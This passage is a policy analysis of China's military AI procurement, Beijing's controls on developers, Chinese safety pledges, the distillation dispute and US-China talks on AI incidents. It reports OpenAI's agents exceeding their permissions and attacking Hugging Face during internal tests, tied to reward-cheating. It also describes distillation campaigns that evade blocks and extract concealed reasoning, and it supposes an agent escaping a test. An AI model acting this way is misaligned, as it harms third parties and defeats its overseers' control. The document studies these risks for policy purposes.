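In a September 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The notices date from January 2023 to December 2024 and name the contract winners. The study defined AI broadly, so the contracts cover drones, robots, simulators and data processing as well as language models.

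Of the 3,789 organisations that bid for these contracts, 1,560 won at least one. McFaul and colleagues researched the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies, and sorted them into three groups.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
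| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The firms in the last row, which the study calls nontraditional vendors, make up 72 percent of the suppliers. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of the firms were founded after 2010. But state-owned enterprises still received about 63 percent of the disclosed value in the table. CETC alone won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor, the speech technology company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

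The nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, almost the same rate as state-owned enterprises (63 percent). This suggests that the newer firms can compete, although the notices list only the three strongest bidders for each contract, which leaves out many failed bids.

Most of the research institutions are civilian universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with old military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, won almost half of this group's 423 contracts. But Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. East China Normal University won five, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their military links, considered it low-risk. The institute had not rated eight of the 51 universities. A foreign lab therefore can't rely on a university's civilian reputation.

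In one contract that comes close to safety research, Beijing Jiaotong University agreed to develop tools for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and reward. McFaul and colleagues think the PLA probably wanted to find out how robust certain systems were. The Chinese military is evidently willing to pay a civilian university to work on dependable AI.

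The data has large gaps. It excludes classified contracts, about a quarter of the notices give no price, and some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing. McFaul and colleagues did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract. The disclosed contracts total $535.5 million over two years, which is tiny compared with the several hundred billion dollars the military spends each year.

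The study also relies on companies' own reports of who owns them, and McFaul and colleagues are almost certain that many nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as nontraditional even though two regional governments invested heavily in it and its founder came from a state aircraft design institute. The company sold the PLA a combat drone, which is unusual because the PLA has historically bought complete weapons systems only from state-owned firms.

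The study shows that the PLA buys AI from many newer firms, but not how much it depends on them. It also can't show that military-civil fusion led these firms to sell to the military, because China's technology industry grew enormously in the same period and companies have their own reasons to bid. Military work can pay better than civilian sales, bring subsidies and lead to further, unadvertised PLA contracts.

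### Commercial models in military use

The private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile mostly make drones, sensors and specialised software. The PLA's requests for AI products show its interest in general-purpose models from leading developers more clearly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 public requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted tools to combine data from many sensors, detect American ships and submarines, create deepfakes and help officers make decisions. Most projects had small budgets and were due within months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests were also very explicit about sensitive uses, probably to attract companies that had never worked for the military.

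McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests that name models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another request concerned a DeepSeek-based system for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber training range that could carry out "intelligent attack".

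The House committees' report gives more recent examples. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a May notice for a project that required four families of models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, to work on an internal network with no internet access. Another notice sought a model to help write medical records. The notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

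The PLA can run many of these models without help from their developers, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Airbnb also uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, for customer support in the United States, and told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA's use of a model is therefore poor evidence that its developer cooperates with the military.

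Zhipu may have closer ties. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA unit responsible for cyber espionage had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Even American labs contribute unintentionally to China's military AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which showed that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. This kind of distillation lets the PLA learn from a lab that refuses any dealings with China.

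### State controls on developers

In 2026 Beijing tightened its control of the leading developers, largely to keep people and technology from leaving China. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that since the start of the year officials had restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips.

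Broader rules took effect on September 15. They let the government stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would not know how widely Beijing applied these powers until there were cases. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, a Thai summary of a Kyodo report, adds that the rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

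The state also limits who can own AI companies and which chips they use. After Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, Beijing made Meta undo the deal and then took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. McFaul and Bresnick report official guidance aimed at reducing Chinese labs' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more domestic chips. The PLA itself has not fully switched to Chinese technology. Many of its notices require it, but in May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls.

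Beijing's attitude to publishing models is less settled. The government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but it has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to the US House Homeland Security Committee.

The travel rules make safety cooperation harder. An engineer at DeepSeek who wants to explain a flaw to an American colleague may need permission to attend the same conference, and officials might treat the explanation as an illegal export of technology. An American lab that shares a method may therefore get nothing in return, even if the Chinese engineers would like to help.

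### How far does the policy reach?

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". In his view, the Party tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. Military-civil fusion is supposed to make every commercial breakthrough available to the PLA, and the laws of 2017 support this. Remler concedes that practical difficulties slow the military's adoption of new technology, but thinks no Chinese company could refuse a Party request for help.

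Kania, who was also affiliated with CNAS, gave a less sweeping account in The Strategy Bridge. She thought China had partly copied the United States, where the armed forces and private companies have worked together since the Second World War. Chinese defence scholars still cited a 1990s report on the subject by an office of the US Congress. A team in Shenzhen that looks for commercial technology for the PLA was known as "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon unit that does the same job. Chinese military researchers often considered the American system more successful than their own.

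Kania found that fusion was still more an ambition than a reality. Chinese technology companies competed fiercely for customers, and not all of them wanted military work. Those with business abroad, such as Alibaba, tended to be less open about any military work they did. Other companies seemed to adopt the language of fusion mainly to get state money. The state could probably seize technology by force if it had to, but it had reason to hold back because using that power too readily could do harm.

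CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles, published between 2020 and 2022, in which Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics discussed obstacles to developing and using military AI.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Remler mainly describes what the state can demand, while Kania describes what it was getting. Kania agreed that a Chinese company was unlikely to refuse outright. Her evidence is also from 2019, before the PLA began asking for commercial language models and the travel restrictions of 2026. But Remler's claim that no company could refuse is hard to test, because a firm that quietly delayed or did poor work for the PLA would not announce it.

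The recent controls suggest that the state is powerful but that its interests differ from those of the companies, which apparently still do things for commercial reasons that the state does not want. Beijing would hardly need to stop executives from leaving or undo a sale to Meta if the boundaries between state and company had collapsed. In September, China's internet regulator was also investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot for allegedly passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA.

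The dispute over whether companies can refuse to cooperate matters less than it used to for models with published weights, because the PLA can use them without the developer's agreement. It matters most for what a company keeps private, such as its training methods.

Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that close ties between state and business, and between civilian and military industry, make it hard for outsiders to tell peaceful uses of a technology from military ones, so they assume the worst. Kot uses this to explain why the United States moved from blocking exports to particular Chinese military users towards restricting advanced technology for the whole country. If Kot is right, the restrictions affect even Chinese labs with no military business, because American officials cannot be sure that a given lab has none.

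### Sharing one safety method with a Chinese lab

Suppose an American lab has developed a way to train AI agents to stop and report when they can't finish a task without exceeding their permissions. OpenAI's agents exceeded theirs instead of stopping when they attacked Hugging Face. Chinese agents with the same fault could attack American systems by accident, so the lab has a reason to share its method and considers offering it to Alibaba.

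At first, only Alibaba's engineers would know how the method worked. But Remler notes that Chinese rules give the authorities access to a model's training data and parameters, and the security services could ask for more. If Alibaba used the method on a Qwen model and published the weights, the PLA could download a better-behaved agent without seeing the method. To train its own specialised systems the same way, it would still need the instructions or have to imitate the behaviour by distillation. Keeping the instructions inside Alibaba would therefore limit the PLA's gains but not eliminate them.

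The method would have military uses. A commander who controls drones through an AI agent wants the agent to stay inside the assigned area and report when it can't complete the mission. Hackers want an agent that stays on its target, because wandering into other networks could reveal the operation. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses among its officers, so it may especially value dependable aids.

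The same training could also prevent military accidents. A drone that strayed across a border, or a cyber weapon that spread to hospitals, could start a crisis that neither government wanted. The United States might therefore prefer Chinese military agents to obey their orders, just as it preferred Soviet missiles to have locks. But the PLA may be limiting its use of AI because AI is unreliable. In the sharing condition, both the rivalry loss and the competitive cost are higher than if Alibaba were only a commercial rival.

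Alibaba could promise to use the method only in civilian products, and it might well intend to keep that promise, since breaking it could lose the company foreign customers. But the promise would not bind the Chinese state, and Alibaba would have little chance of resisting an order from the security services. The American lab would have no good way to check whether the promise was being kept, because much military procurement is secret and company ownership is often obscure. A Chinese lab would have similar doubts about a promise from OpenAI, which supplies models for classified work in the United States.

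Such a promise could still stop Alibaba from passing the method on casually, but the American lab should share only what it could accept the PLA having. It might withhold the training method and offer Alibaba a test that shows whether an agent exceeds its permissions. The PLA could use the test to choose the most dependable model but would not learn from it how to build one.

A test would also give the Chinese state something to enforce. China's internet regulator keeps a register of AI products offered to the public, and developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before launch. Technical standards turn general rules into compulsory tests. If the regulator added the American lab's test, every developer with a public product would have to pass it, including Zhipu, which is on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies. The American lab would only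 need to publish the test, without negotiating with any of them. The American government's own testing framework, by contrast, is voluntary.

Remler sees the Chinese system as an instrument of political control. Developers must ensure, for instance, that their models reflect "socialist core values". But a regulator that can hold back a chatbot over its political answers could do the same to an agent that ignores its permissions.

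The system's gaps are a bigger problem. The register covers products for the public, so it would probably miss military systems and agents that developers use only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so an assessment before launch would have come too late. An assessment also does little for open-weight models, because people can remove the safeguards after release. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that doing this to Zhipu's latest open-weight model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing power. Foreigners would also struggle to find out whether the regulator had made an exception for a developer that the PLA relied on.

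## Safety commitments and distrust between Chinese and American developers

Chinese and American developers have made similar public promises about safety, and each side can use much of what the other publishes. But there is little sign that they privately warn each other about dangers. The best-known private exchange of information among American labs aims to stop Chinese labs from copying their models.

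### What Chinese developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the developers that promised to publish safety policies. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, did not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

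Many more companies signed a Chinese version in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The Alliance is a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, but not Moonshot or StepFun. Each company promised to:

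1. put someone in charge of safety and set "realistic" risk baselines;
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including by attacking them;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. secure its hardware and software and prepare for incidents;
5. tell the public what its models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry;
6. study the risks of new applications, such as agents, and share its findings publicly.

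The sixth promise is to share safety work, but each company decides what to study and which findings to publish. None of the six promises requires a company to warn a competitor about a danger or hold back a model that fails its tests.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, expanded the list in July 2025 in its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The new version adds a seventh promise, to exchange experience with other countries on identifying and reducing risks, and gives more attention to the misuse of advanced AI. It also drops the earlier version's explicit mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents.

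### Have the companies kept their promises?

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was missing from the expanded commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had kept their promises there. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek's absence may mean little, because research institutions launched the expanded version and companies had not yet signed it. DeepSeek and other signatories of the original version had also reportedly published accounts of how they were carrying it out, though these self-reports are weak evidence.

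The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, coordinates the commitments and also tests models. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, three companies that had signed. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models refused only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. These results show that a year later, the commitments had not produced strong safeguards against misuse. They don't prove that any company broke a promise, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it even if it writes attack code.

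More recent signs are mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance.

The companies' motives also seem to differ from those the self-interest prediction assumes. The signatories call their promises "key to earning the trust of the global community", which gives them a reason to appear careful. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, Graylin writes that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as legal compliance, that regulators still take safety to mean mainly controlling information, and that few labs prioritize preventing loss of control. If that is right, Chinese labs do safety work mainly because the state requires it, and they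 will do more of the kinds that matter to foreigners only if the state asks for them.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews.

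The association launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Its members include universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, but no commercial developers. Tsinghua University, one of the members, provides the association's address and telephone number. Other members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association's most prominent figures have warned about catastrophic risks for years. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

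The association's relation to the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who speaks for the association, has said only that it had government support. According to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has confirmed this. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice in international discussions, while leaving itself free to decide later how strictly to regulate at home.

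In mid-2025, the association had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and grown to more than 100 staff. The association did not test models, although several of its members did. A foreign lab could therefore use it to find the right Chinese expert, but could not expect it to examine a DeepSeek model or settle a dispute with Alibaba.

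An American lab also could not treat the association as purely civilian. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides testing services to the arms industry and helps turn military-civilian innovation into products. Tsinghua has won contracts from the Chinese military. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The listing does not forbid conversations about safety, but its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so a cautious lawyer might advise against such conversations.

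The association shows that ideas can spread between countries without a treaty. Its founders took the idea of a safety institute from Britain and the United States and adapted it to Chinese politics, much as the Industry Alliance produced its own version of the Seoul promises. Singer and colleagues consider this kind of borrowing more promising than formal agreements. So far, it has spread vocabulary and institutions faster than it has changed what labs do.

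### Sharing without an agreement

Chinese and American developers already share safety work by publishing it, which requires neither a contract nor trust between their governments. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to evaluate both Chinese and foreign models. They ran tests with Inspect, software that Britain's AI safety institute had released for anyone to use.

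Chinese labs can also read much of what American labs have learned from their failures. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack explains which tendencies made its agents dangerous, and engineers at Alibaba can check Qwen for them. The 2025 cross-tests and the joint papers on jailbreaks and on monitoring models' reasoning are also public. These publications more often show how to find a problem than how to remove it through training.

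Chinese safety work can also be useful to American developers. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, which tests whether a model can attack realistic networks, with several computers and working defences, instead of isolated exercises. None of the seven models tested got past the defences. Models have improved greatly since then, but an American lab can run the same test on a new one. In October Concordia AI also covered how DeepSeek discourages its agents from cheating to earn rewards in training, one of the behaviours that OpenAI blamed for the attack.

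The weights of Chinese models are useful for safety. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and a joint American and British evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier, according to Lawfare. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open model GLM 5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Zhipu thus helped an American company deal with an American lab's accident without deciding to do so.

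Publishing a model's weights also gives everyone its dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit this before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training, while keeping general coding skills, to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing the material suits an open model better than teaching it to refuse, because users can often train refusals away but would have to teach the model the missing skills themselves.

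Moonshot gave up something of value, since security firms would pay for those skills. It went further than the Chinese commitments require, though it was not among their first signatories. The state may still have influenced it. A week earlier, Beijing had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before that, but it may have expected the rules.

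Chinese labs opened their models mainly for business reasons rather than for safety. Graylin reports that Chinese customers pay little for text models and that foreign demand drives the labs' growth, so free weights help them find users abroad. The labs could stop sharing if their business strategy changes or if the government orders them to. By early July, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026). However, lab leaders told Graylin that they felt no pressure to close their weights.

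### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, has damaged relations between the two countries' labs more than anything else. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fox News). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations against each.

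| Company | Among the 17 signatories? | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | No | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Yes | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Yes | Extracting written reasoning and training data; trying to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool |
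| StepFun | No | Taking reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Yes | Billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, operators opened false accounts and sent requests through resellers that hid the requests' origin. They asked models to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which the American labs normally conceal. If a lab blocked one route, the operators' software switched to another.

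This detail makes the accusation more credible, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the best evidence is in the American labs' own records. The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

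A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), provides some independent evidence. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in other languages. These papers confirm that training on American models' output is common, but they don't show anyone extracting billions of tokens through false accounts. The researchers probably didn't consider the practice shameful, since they published it.

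At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. As eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes, the American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate but object to the false accounts and the evasion. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. The Chinese defence therefore leaves the agencies' objections largely unanswered.

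The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of these people is neutral. The Jiao Tong researchers started from a model that Alibaba had already built, which suggests that distillation adds to a lab's own work without replacing it, although Alibaba's model may itself have learned from American outputs. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without those outputs.

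How much American labs gain by shutting out Chinese developers depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If distillation is the main cause, blocking it would widen the American lead and could give American labs time to work on safety. If it is a minor cause, Chinese models will keep improving anyway, and American labs will have less contact with the people who build them.

### Cooperation against outsiders

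American labs have good reason to help each other detect distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), compares the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" of legitimate requests, and thinks sharing information could help. A lab might share details of suspicious accounts, the resellers they use and the prompts they send. Several of the alleged campaigns targeted more than one lab's models, so comparing requests could reveal patterns in activity that looks harmless to each lab alone.

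The labs have said little in public about what they exchange. They can share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but competition law has made its members cautious about doing so. The September advisory recommends such sharing, which makes it easier to defend politically but gives the labs no legal protection.

An example with invented numbers shows why American labs have a strong motive to warn each other. Suppose two labs would each lose 50 if a campaign against either one succeeded, because a cheap Chinese model would then take customers from both. If one lab's warning lowers the chance that a campaign against the other succeeds by 10 percentage points, the sender gains 5 on average, even though its rival was the target. The warning reveals almost nothing about the sender's own models and does not improve the rival's product.

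The two American labs are cooperating out of self-interest, to avoid a rivalry loss. Such a loss usually discourages sharing, but these labs face it from the same Chinese competitor, which makes them more willing to help each other. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether fear of an accident would lead either of them to share safety work.

The labs have a safety argument against distillation. Anthropic says that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That may well be true, and it is a reason to oppose distillation even without commercial rivalry. But if the labs worried mainly about missing safeguards, they would also want to help Chinese developers add their own, and they have put much more public effort into blocking those developers.

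Excluding Chinese developers seems to strengthen cooperation among American labs on catching distillers. It gives close competitors a common opponent and a cause that Washington supports. That cause has also helped promote the proposed antitrust exemption, which would protect other kinds of safety cooperation. A channel the labs built to catch distillers could later carry incident reports.

There is little evidence that the effect spreads further. American labs also have to guard against distillation by each other, and they have different interests in Chinese progress. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models and would lose from a ban. Treating China as the common opponent also makes pacing harder, because any American lab can cite its Chinese rivals as a reason not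 to slow down.

### What safety knowledge stays behind

Chinese and American developers can still read each other's published tests and papers. Information that labs share only in confidence, such as a new, unfixed jailbreak or an account of a near miss, is the least likely to reach the other country. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on Qwen, particularly if Qwen was trained on Claude's answers. An American lab can warn the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, but Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is not a member.

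Attempts to stop distillation could also damage the open exchange. The September advisory suggests that labs subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Like distillation, a safety evaluation sends a model thousands of unusual questions, some about its reasoning. If Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated Claude, Anthropic might mistake it for a distiller, and the laboratory could unknowingly publish false results. American labs would have to decide which Chinese researchers to trust with accurate answers.

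Sanctions would add to the problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that companies whose distillation amounts to theft could be added to the Entity List, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Listing a commercial lab would make American lawyers as wary of it as they already have reason to be of the Beijing Academy.

The Chinese participants Graylin met were willing to cooperate, but they also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several argued that American limits on chip exports make models less safe, because labs with little computing power test them less thoroughly. The argument is self-serving, and a lab with more chips might use them all to build stronger models. But if it is even partly right, Chinese labs would benefit more than American ones from tests that others have already developed.

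CAICT observes that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws and values. Each side could learn from the other's methods, though American labs have little use for tests of political content. Third countries can pass on some of these methods. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and an American lab could read the results without dealing with a listed organisation.

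Participants at the Shanghai conference proposed a common vocabulary for incidents, a standard form for reporting them, and agreed thresholds for how urgently to respond. This is more modest than joint research, and labs could adopt it without revealing how they train their models. The Chinese commitments do not currently require developers to tell foreign labs about accidents. If Alibaba's agents escaped from a test and attacked a company abroad, American labs might first hear of it from the victim, as the public did when Hugging Face was attacked.

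## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

As far as is publicly known, American and Chinese labs have no private channel for warning each other about accidents. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set one up between themselves.

### The September agreement

The American and Chinese governments both signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss the subject in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's commerce ministry counts a session during September's trade talks as the first AI dialogue since that revival, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI,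 to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026)). The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). This made agreement easier, but meant that Washington offered nothing on one of China's main complaints.

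The two governments announced the result after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese State Council said it would be in November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

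Neither passage defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. According to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026), by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would happen after an alert, or what the response time would be.

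Chinese negotiators seem to have known about these gaps. One of them told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media account, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The account suggests three subjects:

1. Risk levels: what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
2. Incident reports: which incidents a government must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to.
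3. A wider framework: China should take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries should have a voice.

The second subject matters most for the channel because, without a deadline and a list of reportable incidents, each government can decide after an accident whether it had promised to report it.

### What came of November

On November 10, Bessent said Washington and Beijing would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

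Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies this to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The narrower version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small skirmish. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge.

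Trump told NBC that he and Xi both saw value in minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of dialogue they had planned. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account reports one. On November 24, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article in the Chinese publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

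So far the two governments have shared statements of concern and promised to share more. They have not announced any exchange of test results or incident reports, and nothing they have promised would slow a developer down.

Attaching the AI talks to trade negotiations helps because senior officials meet often and both sides want the meetings to continue. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too, and trade officials don't control military AI. The two armed forces are planning a separate memorandum on crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

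### Which accidents would a government report?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese test and disrupts American hospitals. If the United States traces the disruption to China without having heard from Beijing, it has a 10 percent chance of mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliating, which would do China 500 units of harm. A prompt warning lowers this chance to 2 percent, but does China 15 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets.

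If China keeps quiet, it loses 50 on average when the United States traces the attack and nothing when it doesn't. If China sends a warning, it loses 25 in either case: 10 from the remaining risk of retaliation and 15 from the admission. China therefore does better by warning only if the chance of being traced is more than one half.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds for both countries. A government has good reason to report an accident that the other side would discover anyway. Reporting it could prevent a war that neither wanted, which may be the channel's most valuable use. But a near miss inside a lab would usually stay secret, even though other developers could learn a lot from it. 玉渊谭天 argues that without reports there will be no record of cases, and without cases nobody can understand how the risks develop. That is a good argument for the channel, but self-interest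 alone gives neither government much reason to supply those cases.

A government also can't report what its labs have not noticed. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing until then. A short deadline for governments to notify each other would therefore achieve little unless each government also required its developers to watch their agents closely and report accidents to it.

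The most dangerous accidents might involve military systems, because the victim would be more likely to assume an attack. A government would also reveal more by admitting to such an accident, since doing so could show that it had a cyber weapon and what the weapon could do.

### What rivals can share at low risk

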